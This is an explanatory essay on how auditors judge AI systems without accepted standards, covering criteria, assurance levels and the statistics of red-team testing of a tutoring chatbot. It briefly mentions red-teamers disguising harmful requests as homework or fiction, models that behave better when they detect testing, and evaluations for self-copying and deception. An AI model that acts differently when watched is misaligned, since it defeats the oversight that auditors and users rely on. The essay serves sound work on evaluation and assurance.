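# How auditors judge AI systems before accepted standards exist

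## What an AI audit is and what is missing without a standard

An AI audit is an independent examination that compares an AI system, or the organisation behind it, with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. It is modelled on financial auditing, where accountants have followed published rules for decades. A standard is a published set of criteria or audit methods that the field accepts and that no single auditor or client controls. No such standard exists for much of what people now want to know about AI systems.

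The lack of a standard now matters in practice in the United States. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise carries out part of the White House accord of 29 September, a voluntary two-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the role as an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether a company's safety controls work. As Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define a qualified assessor or independence and has no rule on conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain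 from stricter entry rules, but nothing in Mascellino's account of the text contradicts the point. A second auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argued for rules on commercial grounds, saying that without a credible market, auditors who skimp can undercut those who do the work properly.

### The parts of an audit

The example of SmartLoan, an invented lender, helps to distinguish the parts of an audit. It appears in Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors that follows an audit process from the accounting firm KPMG. SmartLoan uses an AI system to score credit applicants. The system approves some, rejects others and sends the rest to staff for review.

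The auditor examines the scoring system and measures it against a set of statements, called criteria, which in the article cover fairness, reliability and security. Evidence comes from tests of the system and from the lender's records of how it built and monitors the system. The auditor then concludes whether the evidence meets the criteria. SmartLoan, the client, pays the auditor and controls access to the records. The people who rely on the report, such as applicants, investors or a regulator, normally never see the evidence. They have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence from the client is very important.

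Much of what is called an audit lacks one of these parts. A company's internal audit team has evidence and criteria but is not independent of the company. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. The news organisation ProPublica was independent when it investigated COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, in 2016, but it had no client to give it access to the files.

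Criteria are the hardest part of an AI audit to supply. Suppose SmartLoan's system approves 60% of male applicants and 51% of female applicants. An auditor can measure that gap of nine percentage points exactly and still be unable to say whether the system is fair. "Fairness" becomes a usable criterion only when someone has decided whether to compare all applicants or only those with similar incomes and debts, and has set a pass mark for how large a gap is acceptable.

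### Audits and evaluations

A technical evaluation measures what a system does under set conditions. Often the evaluator uses a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a model might complete 40 of 100 hacking exercises. An auditor treats this number as evidence and then asks whether the developer released the same version that the evaluator tested, whether the safeguards were switched on, and whether 40 is above the level at which the developer had promised extra protection.

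Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, build this difference into their proposal for auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model that passes every test can still do harm if thieves copy it or staff use an unreleased version inside the company.

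The error is common in published work. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe a study that was meant to audit AI systems for classifying melanoma but reported only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches). The study did not measure how doctors used the output. They also cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" does not distinguish between the two kinds of work, so a company could conclude that a batch of model tests satisfies it.

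### Following the rules and having good rules

Even a complete audit may address a narrower question than its readers have in mind. Suppose a developer's safety framework, its own published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, requires tests for dangerous capabilities every six months. An auditor can check the dates and the records and conclude that the developer complied. But the framework can't establish whether testing every six months is often enough, because its rules are what is in doubt. To judge whether those rules are adequate, the auditor needs criteria from a source other than the developer.

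Brundage and colleagues want auditors to hold a company both to its own stated policies and to regulations and industry best practice, and to be able to define their own measures where the company's choice seems poor. Auditors can apply regulations and best practice only to the extent that these have content. The accord set no dates, but the deadlines its six signatories later agreed with the administration's AI task force show the difficulty. As Stan reported them, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they are due to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls, and the companies will set those standards themselves.

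An audit's scope can mislead in much the same way. Desai describes a firm that agrees to examine a narrow set of controls and issues a favourable report. Every sentence in the report may be true, but customers take it for an endorsement of the whole system.

### How sure the auditor is, and what the auditor can conclude

Assurance is the confidence that an independent practitioner's conclusion gives to the people who rely on it. ISAE 3000, the international rulebook for assurance work outside financial statements, defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the higher one, practitioners gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then state that in their opinion the system meets the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less, often mainly interviews and a review of figures, and report only that they found nothing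 to suggest that the system fails the criteria. At SmartLoan, limited assurance might mean questioning the modelling team and reading its bias reports. Reasonable assurance would probably mean drawing a fresh sample of applications and running the tests again.

The level of assurance does not show how demanding the criteria are. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a company meets a very weak rule, so the reader has good reason to believe the company complies, even though complying matters little.

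Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines more of the company, until at the top the auditor can rule out material deception by the developer. They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so by their account no auditor today can rule out such deception.

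The formal conclusion of an audit is the opinion. Financial auditors have four kinds:

- An unmodified or "clean" opinion: the accounts are right in all material respects.
- A qualified opinion: they are right except for a stated problem.
- An adverse opinion: the problems are so pervasive that the accounts as a whole mislead.
- A disclaimer of opinion: the auditor could not get enough evidence and reaches no conclusion.

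The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of large online platforms, and the auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. To choose among these, the auditor has to decide which flaws matter. An accountant can usually set that threshold as a sum of money, but there is no agreed threshold for judging a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of fifty thousand.

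### What a standard does in a financial audit

Accountants have standards that define what counts as good enough, and AI auditors mostly lack them. For example, a company holds 10,000 lamps that cost it €40 each. Fashion has changed, so the lamps now sell for €35, and selling one costs €2. IAS 2, the international accounting standard for inventories, requires the company to value its stock at cost or at what a sale would bring in after expenses, whichever is lower. The lamps therefore belong in the accounts at €330,000, and a figure of €400,000 is wrong.

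A separate auditing standard, ISA 501, covers how to check. If the stock is material to the accounts, the auditor must attend the physical count, unless that is impracticable, and make test counts there. An auditor who only read the warehouse manager's spreadsheet would have broken the rule, even if the spreadsheet later turned out to be correct.

Auditing the lamps still takes judgment, because somebody has to estimate what they will sell for. But two auditors working independently would both go to the warehouse and both object to the €400,000 figure. If the same two auditors examined SmartLoan's system, they would have no common figure for an acceptable gap between groups and no common procedure for measuring one. Verma and colleagues list the absence of standard audit tools and metrics among the main obstacles to AI auditing. Another obstacle they identify is that developers often treat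 documentation as slow and optional, so the records an auditor would want to inspect may not exist.

### What exists in late 2026

Several documents cover part of this subject. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance that divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST deliberately left each organisation to decide its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept, so a company can follow the framework closely and still set whatever limits it likes.

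ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Independent bodies certify companies against it, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those bodies. According to Compact's article, ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover the assurance of individual AI systems, and nobody has yet aligned it with ISAE 3000 or with SOC 2, the American scheme for reports on a service company's controls.

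In Europe the AI Act sets out, in general terms, requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The detail is to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the official publication of the reference to the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). This standard covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk AI, so it too is a standard for how an organisation works.

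Standards bodies are still drafting other standards, and not very openly. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on how these bodies work. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reported that an amending regulation postponed the AI Act's deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

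### Why a certified company can have an unsafe model

A management-system certificate covers a company's procedures rather than the quality of its products. In the SmartLoan example, the lender has a written policy on bias and a committee that meets every quarter, reviews approval rates by sex and records its decision. A certification auditor reads the policy, samples the minutes, interviews two members and finds everything in order. The committee has reviewed the nine-point gap four times and accepted it each time. The certificate is accurate, but an applicant can learn from it only that the committee considered whether the system treats women fairly.

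Even with the certificate, the model is safe only if the company's process includes a strict enough limit and the model stays within it. Auditors have to judge whether the limit is strict enough and test the model to see whether it stays within it. Compact's article distinguishes "qualitative" testing of the controls around a system from "quantitative" testing of its behaviour, for example by feeding it hostile inputs or checking that similar cases get similar answers. The article recommends that auditors do both. Tests alone would not be enough, because developers keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Good management is some reason to expect that the company will notice when this happens.

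The same article argues that auditors don't need to wait for standards, because experienced IT auditors can choose criteria suited to the case and apply professional judgment. This seems possible, since auditors already work this way. The article concedes that adaptable criteria may make audits inconsistent with one another, and recommends relying on recognised frameworks, naming ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and the NIST framework. None of the three contains a pass mark for a credit-scoring model, so an auditor who follows this advice still has to find one.

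### How settled the research is

Academic work on AI auditing has not filled the gap. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for audits that cover not just the model but how an AI system's parts fit with each other and with their surroundings, and found 58. Of these, 38 (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an audit method rather than apply an existing one. Only 26 (44.8%) use the word "auditor" for anyone involved, and most of those give no information about the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Developers of the audited system take part in 46.6% of the audits. Across the documents, there are 33 different qualities to assess, with about seven in each document.

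For comparison, Davis and colleagues write that the same kind of audit in aerospace requires independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard or certification framework, and evidence at the level of the requirement. A claim about a whole aircraft therefore needs a test of the whole aircraft.

The review's figures need some care because its search ended in November 2024, it left out ISO standards, and it covers one specialised branch of AI auditing, in which proposals may well outnumber finished audits by more than they do elsewhere. Still, 34.5% of the documents describe audits that end in a pass, a fail or some other categorical result, while only 3.4% produce a standard or a certification. Where explicit performance standards were less settled, the audits relied on experts in the field to interpret the findings and decide what was acceptable.

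## Where auditors get their criteria

When no accepted standard exists for an AI system, an auditor may take criteria from almost anywhere, including the client, as long as the criteria are suitable. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. They must also be available to the people who will rely on the report.

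The IAASB normally presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process. It calls these established criteria, and few exist for AI. Brown (2026) observes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that most AI auditors work with criteria developed for the particular job, so they have to satisfy themselves that the criteria are suitable. Brown runs BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits.

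### The suitability test

Suppose that SmartLoan, the invented lender, claims that its scoring system treats men and women fairly. A criterion for testing that claim can fail in five ways:

- Relevant criteria produce results that help readers make a decision. The share of women in the system's training data tells an applicant little about how the system will treat her.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change a reader's decision. SmartLoan's system sets interest rates as well as approving loans, so a criterion that covers only approvals would miss a higher rate for women.
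- Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different auditors use them. "The system does not unreasonably disadvantage women" fails, because two auditors could disagree about what is unreasonable.
- Neutral criteria are free from bias. If SmartLoan learns that its approval gap is nine percentage points and then sets the limit at ten, the limit is not neutral.
- Understandable criteria give results that readers can follow. Most applicants could make nothing of a limit on "equalised odds difference", a measure of how far error rates differ between groups, unless the report explained it.

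SmartLoan's criteria might also not be available to the people who rely on the audit. A report that the system "meets the agreed fairness criteria" is of little use to applicants if the criteria are in a confidential contract.

The IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations as criteria. Brown applies this to AI, arguing that nobody can audit the bare claim that a system is fair.

If the criteria fail the test, the auditor has to raise the problem with the client and, if nothing changes, refuse the job as an assurance engagement. An auditor who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing, and one who stays can't give a clean conclusion. Offering limited assurance doesn't help, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. The only exception is when a law obliges the auditor to go ahead, but the report then cannot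 claim to follow ISAE 3000.

American rules are similar. *AT Section 101*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, lists four attributes of suitable criteria: objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. Criteria are measurable if competent people using them would ordinarily get materially similar results, and auditors should turn down work where the criteria are too subjective for that. It also makes the client, or whoever is responsible for the thing being audited, responsible for selecting the criteria, regardless of who wrote them.

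The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is revising its own version of these rules. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026), the new text would apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, if the institute adopts it. The drafts add sections on sustainability information but none on AI.

Several sets of criteria can pass the test for the same subject. Both rulebooks use the example of customer satisfaction. One company might measure it by the number of complaints it resolves to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. A shop with no local competitor could resolve few complaints and still get many repeat purchases.

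### Six sources and their weaknesses

The easiest criteria to find are the developer's own policies and claims. Brown reports that audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) consisted mostly of procedural questions, such as whether a platform had followed its stated policies. The auditor has a written text and usually some records to compare it with, but the company decided how demanding that text would be.

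Auditors also borrow legal rules that regulators wrote for other purposes. In 1978 US agencies issued guidelines on how employers select staff, including the four-fifths rule, a rough threshold for unequal selection rates. Lam and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, drew on those guidelines for their test of statistical significance in AI hiring tools. But some hiring tools only rank candidates and display them in pages, and recruiters may contact mainly the people on the first page. The old rule can't settle whether "selected" means appearing on that page, getting an interview or getting the job, so the auditor has to decide.

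General frameworks such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are another source. An auditor can turn each heading into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company has assessed the risks of bias. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY explains that auditors find they need to add to such frameworks because people will tolerate far less imprecision from an AI system that performs heart surgery than from one that books a holiday. A checklist doesn't account for that difference. *Compact* likewise tells auditors to use criteria as a starting point, not a checklist.

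Many firms have their own methods. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) lists products from each of the four largest accounting firms, including PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit and Deloitte's Trustworthy AI Framework. ISAE 3000 allows criteria that a firm developed for sale, but readers must be able to see them, and a firm may not want to publish what it sells. Clients can also shop around for an auditor, and Lam and colleagues warn that almost nothing stops an auditor from making its audit easy to pass to win business.

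Instead of setting an absolute limit, auditors can compare a system with something that already exists. The US Food and Drug Administration clears most AI medical devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. This is practical, but the older device may not have been very good, and if each new device is slightly worse than the last, the tenth could be much worse than the first. Similarly, SmartLoan's system might be less biased than the loan officers it replaced and still be unfair. The auditor must also decide whether to compare the system with the average officer or the best one.

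Finally, the auditor can negotiate criteria with the client or with the people the system affects. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, told the Journal of Accountancy about a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor first considers which risks it faces and what it wants to guard against, which later helps determine the criteria. A vendor could leave out the risk that worries it most. Involving the report's readers partly addresses this, and the IAASB treats an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if those readers helped choose the criteria. However, parents who agree on criteria with a chatbot company may not speak for other parents. Under the PCAOB text, if only the people who took part are likely to understand the criteria, the auditor should restrict the report to them, so the company couldn't use it in advertising.

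### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues give the most detailed procedure for turning a law into criteria. All of them worked for BABL AI, which had used the method since 2022 for audits under New York City's Local Law 144, the law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lam and colleagues call the method a criterion audit: an independent outside evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law. The system must satisfy all the criteria, and each must be concrete enough for the auditor to decide from the available evidence whether the system meets it.

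They also require that the criteria be standardised and public, that the audit measure compliance with a specific framework, that auditors have standard training and accreditation, and that at least part of the results be public.

The auditor first writes the criteria. For the New York law, Lam and colleagues wrote 14. Eight concern the analysis of disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes between groups. For instance, the company must define what counts as a positive outcome for a candidate and justify its choice. Three concern governance and require the company to name someone accountable for bias who has real influence over product changes. The last three require a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates the relevant risks of bias.

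The audit then has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews, and which of the company's processes are relevant.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more where necessary and forms an initial opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a bias calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
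4. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may check the draft for factual errors.
5. The system receives a certificate that shows the outcome.

Auditors can run tests themselves or examine tests the company has run. The New York criteria take the second approach, which is more efficient when a company has an internal audit team and many algorithms. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping.

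The New York law explicitly requires only the disparate impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added the criteria on governance and risk because they think numbers alone can't capture bias, a view found in much of the research they cite. The view is reasonable, but it means six of the 14 criteria come from the auditor's judgment about what the law ought to cover. A competitor could satisfy the same law by calculating only the ratios, and would probably charge less.

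The method also depends on the quality of the law. If the requirements are too broad, almost any company can meet them, and if they are too narrow, the audit becomes box-ticking. The New York law doesn't require a tool to pass its audit. Lam and colleagues support their method mainly with their own experience of using it. They don't compare the verdicts of different auditors who apply the 14 criteria, which would be the most direct test of the criteria's reliability.

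### Making "safe for teenagers" testable

Imagine that a company claims: "Our tutoring chatbot is safe for teenagers." An auditor can't accept the claim in that form because it specifies no behaviour and no limit. A sensible first step is to ask who will read the report. Suppose it is a head teacher who is deciding whether to give the chatbot to pupils aged 13 to 17, and who is worried about dangerous instructions, pupils in distress and sexual conversations. The auditor could then write three criteria:

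1. The chatbot does not give pupils usable instructions for seriously harming themselves or others.
2. When a pupil shows signs of a risk of self-harm, the chatbot does not encourage it and directs the pupil to a trusted adult or a crisis service.
3. The chatbot does not take part in romantic or sexual conversation with pupils.

These criteria are testable, but each still needs a method and a pass mark. One auditor might consider a chatbot safe if it resists attempts to make it misbehave, while another might consider it safe if it does no harm in ordinary use. The table uses invented numbers to show how each auditor might complete the criteria.

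| Criterion | Version A: under pressure | Version B: in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | Specialists write 500 requests, many disguised as homework or fiction. At most 5 get a usable answer. | The auditor reads 5,000 random sessions from a school term. None contains usable instructions. |
| Pupils in distress | The auditor sends 200 single messages, some explicit and some only hinting at self-harm. At least 98% get the right response. | The auditor reads in full every session flagged for possible self-harm. The chatbot responds rightly throughout in at least 95%. |
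| Romantic or sexual conversation | Testers make 300 attempts to start one. At most 3 succeed. | The auditor checks the same 5,000 sessions. At most 1 contains such a conversation. |

The same chatbot could pass one version and fail the other. It might pass the self-harm test in version A by recognising a single message about self-harm every time, but treat the same remark as a joke after an hour of algebra. Or specialists might trick it into explaining how to make a poison, although no pupil in the logs had ever tried this.

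Both versions could pass the suitability test, so the choice between them depends on what the reader needs to know. A head teacher whose pupils use the chatbot in supervised lessons might prefer version B, while one who expects pupils to try to break it might prefer version A. Version B also requires logs from real pupils, which don't exist until the chatbot is in use.

Neither version is necessarily complete. A chatbot would lose no marks under either for refusing to discuss human reproduction with a biology class, so a head teacher who considered that a failing would need a fourth criterion. An auditor might also find good criteria for distress but none for the rest. The IAASB allows an engagement to cover only part of a subject, though the auditor may need to make clear in the report that it doesn't cover the whole. The auditor should also consider whether the company has left out more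 important parts with worse results.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

Brown thinks that accountants already have the rules they need for auditing AI and lack only the criteria to judge it by. They settled long ago how independent an auditor must be, how to weigh evidence and how to report a conclusion, and Brown worries that people who rewrite these rules for AI will produce weaker ones. Brown's main evidence is the DSA, whose audit rules the European Commission modelled on ISAE 3000. By Brown's account, the large accounting firms handled questions about procedures well but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved. Hardly any criteria existed for that, so each firm had to develop its own from the law.

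Brown expects the missing criteria to be developed eventually, as they were for environmental, cybersecurity and sustainability audits, and names two other gaps. AI systems can give different answers to the same question, so auditors need guidance on how many answers to sample. And few people have both assurance skills and the technical knowledge to evaluate a model.

Accountants make much the same case. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that a rigorous assurance process carries over from one subject to another. A report covered in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* urged accountants to help shape the criteria for AI. Accountants would gain work if AI assurance followed their rules. BABL AI also has an interest, since it sells audits and training and had pressed the Commission to take this approach.

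Terzis and colleagues, who are legal scholars, doubt that the missing content can simply be added. The DSA requires auditors to consider open-ended risks, such as those to democratic processes, and to take account of the platform's social context. No settled method exists for this, so much of the judgement rests on the auditor's professional discretion and "socio-political vision". They point to differences between organisations that already evaluate AI, each of which started from its own idea of what could go wrong. METR tests whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, Apollo Research looks for deception, and Fiddler's auditing tool covers qualities such as robustness, fairness and privacy.

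Terzis and colleagues also argue that assurance rules favour whatever is easy to repeat. Reasonable assurance depends on professionals sharing methods and norms, but a good study of how a platform affects public debate may need a new method each time. In the Commission's consultation on the DSA audit rules, Booking.com similarly said that other sectors generally reserve reasonable assurance for highly quantitative subjects. Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will therefore avoid difficult social questions. They could do so under the DSA, which lets an auditor leave out an element if the report explains why it was impossible to audit.

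This 2024 argument was based on the legal texts, companies' consultation responses and the history of the accounting industry, so it was a prediction about DSA audits rather than a finding. Brown later described firms that managed the procedures but lacked criteria for the algorithms, which is consistent with the prediction. ISAE 3000 is more flexible than the argument might suggest. It requires reasonably consistent results but lets auditors judge the relative importance of the five characteristics, so an auditor could accept somewhat less consistency for a more complete picture.

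Firms may not do this. In the chatbot example, two people will probably disagree more often about a long conversation than about a single reply, so version A is easier to repeat and defend. An auditing firm might choose version A for that reason, even if the head teacher would learn more from version B.

Brown's approach seems likely to work for claims such as "the chatbot does not give instructions for self-harm", where most people agree on what the harm is and the remaining work is mainly technical. It is less promising for questions such as whether a recommendation algorithm damages democratic debate, because people disagree about what would count as damage, and anyone writing criteria would have to take a side. Terzis and colleagues don't object to auditors using their own judgment on such questions if they state their assumptions openly.

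### When the company writes its own criteria

An audit becomes circular when the audited company writes the criteria, because a clean opinion may mean only that the company kept its own promises. Suppose one AI developer promises to have outsiders test its security every month but misses two months in a year, while another promises one test a year and carries it out. If the auditor holds each developer to its own policy, the first may get a qualified opinion and the second a clean one, even though the first was tested ten times as often.

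This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that expects to miss a target can lower it before the audit, and a report that covers only compliance with the current policy won't show the change.

The suitability test in ISAE 3000 offers some protection against criteria that require almost nothing, but less against criteria that are weak. Under the test, criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they would make the report misleading to its readers. An auditor could therefore refuse to certify a developer as "secure" on the basis of a policy that only requires staff to have passwords. It would be harder to reject one security test a year as too few, because no standard sets a minimum.

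Auditors can also help set the criteria they audit against. Under the DSA, platforms draft the first benchmarks for their own audits. Terzis and colleagues expect platforms and auditors to settle these benchmarks together over the years, a process they call "benchmark-as-we-go". If a company adopts a benchmark its auditor suggested, the auditor will be checking its own advice in the next audit.

Bank loan contracts often require the borrower to keep its debts below a certain level, and accountants have long checked whether borrowers comply. The bank negotiated the limit and will read the accountant's report, so it can decide whether the limit is strict enough. The public, by contrast, had no part in writing AI developers' policies.

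Checking whether a company keeps its promises is still useful. An auditor with access to the records can tell whether a developer carried out the security tests it announced, which outsiders can't. A developer that knows it will be audited also has more reason to carry them out. A false claim can also have legal consequences, since US consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers.

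The audit can also improve the promises. An auditor who applies the suitability test has to reject a policy of testing security "regularly", so the developer must name a frequency. If one developer then publishes a promise to test twelve times a year and another publishes a promise to test once, anybody can compare the two and ask why they differ.

These benefits depend on how the auditor words the report. If it says "the company complied with version 3 of its own security policy", readers know what the auditor checked and against which criteria, but "the company's security is adequate" goes beyond the evidence. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor must warn readers when the criteria serve a special purpose, and may add that they come from neither a law nor a recognised body of experts.

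## How evidence becomes a verdict that can be defended

Once the criteria are in place, the auditor has to get from test results to a signed opinion. Statistics help, but the auditor still chooses what to test, how hard to try to make the system fail, what counts as a failure and how much doubt to accept. Suppose one criterion is that the tutoring chatbot from the previous section does not give pupils usable instructions for seriously harming themselves or others. The auditor sends it 300 requests for such instructions and gets no usable instructions back.

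### What 300 clean tests show

If the chatbot fails on 1% of such requests, it has a 99% chance of passing each test and a 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, chance of passing all 300. A clean record is therefore unlikely if the failure rate is 1% or higher, though it does not prove that the chatbot never fails. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

For n tests with no failures, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the formula and the results for 20 and 50 tests. The table adds larger samples.

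| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The figures in the last column hold only if every conversation carries the same risk as a test. If only one conversation in a thousand includes a request for dangerous instructions, a million conversations a day contain 1,000 such requests, and a 1% failure rate means ten failures a day. An auditor who quotes a bound should therefore say whether it applies to requests or conversations.

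Audit samples can be much smaller than 300. To check that SmartLoan encrypts its data, Compact suggests examining about 5 to 10 data-handling operations. If ten checks find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. That may be good enough for encryption, because ordinary software tends to treat every record the same way. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a handful of good answers is much weaker evidence.

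### Choosing the sample

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble what the system will meet in use. AI tests often break both assumptions.

Test writers usually produce prompts from a few templates, so a chatbot that resists one version will probably resist the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this. The auditor divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts from each template and ρ measures how similar their results are. If the auditor wrote 25 templates with 12 variants each and ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 1.55, so the 300 tests count as about 194 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.5%. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, 300 tests would count as only 88. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends modeling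 the clustering statistically where it matters.

Differences between tests and real use are harder to correct for. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that real attackers may well write prompts like those in the test sets, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to check this. Without some reason to think that tests resemble real use, a test that finds no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use. Models can also behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

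AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, so what their test results show also depends on whether they keep their progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. An evaluator lets the agent try each step ten times, and it fails all 40 attempts. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress, because it then needs to succeed only once at each step. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in use than in the test, which the test cannot establish.

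### How hard the testers try

An auditor has to decide who tests the chatbot, how long they work, what tools they have and whether the chatbot's filters are switched on. These choices affect how strong the evidence is. For example, 300 requests from a chemist who knows how to disguise a question are stronger evidence than 300 that an intern copied from a list.

In Kaur's analysis, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial, because the messages depend on one another. But that trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose the expert would break an unsafe chatbot 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the expert fails, the odds that the chatbot is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that auditors would need about 4,400 fixed prompts to get equally strong evidence on whether a harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%.

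A high success rate is not enough to make a tester useful. If a tester would break an unsafe chatbot 90% of the time and an acceptable one 85% of the time, a failed attack reduces the odds that the chatbot is unsafe by only a third.

An auditor can check how good the testers are by giving them a system with a known fault, which Kaur calls a positive control. The company might supply a version of the chatbot without its safeguards. If the testers get dangerous instructions from that version in only half of their attempts, their failure to get them from the real chatbot is weak evidence that it is safe. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the testers succeeded with them.

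### Scoring replies and deciding when to stop

Suppose one of the 300 replies names two household chemicals that pupils should never mix but gives no quantities. If the auditor counts this as a warning, there are no failures and the upper bound stays at 1%. If the auditor counts it as a usable instruction, there is one failure and the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, even before any correction for similar prompts.

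The auditor may ask a toxicologist to decide. The IAASB allows auditors to use experts, but the audit report must not imply that this reduces the auditor's responsibility for the conclusion.

Many evaluators use an AI model as the judge because paying people to read thousands of replies is expensive. If the judge misses one failure in five, 300 tests with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%. The auditor can estimate the share of failures the judge misses by having people score a sample of the replies, including some that the judge passed.

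Auditors also have to choose a unit to score, such as the prompt or the response. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, a much older model, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. The share of those responses that was harmful matters because users receive individual responses, but readers can't work it out from the card.

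Auditors can also mislead themselves by changing the number of tests as results come in. Suppose the auditor plans to pass the chatbot after 300 tests without a failure but, if one fails, to continue to 473 and pass it if there are no more failures. Either rule alone, no failures in 300 tests or at most one in 473, would pass a chatbot with a 1% failure rate at most 5% of the time. Together they pass it about 7.5% of the time, because the chatbot gets two chances to pass.

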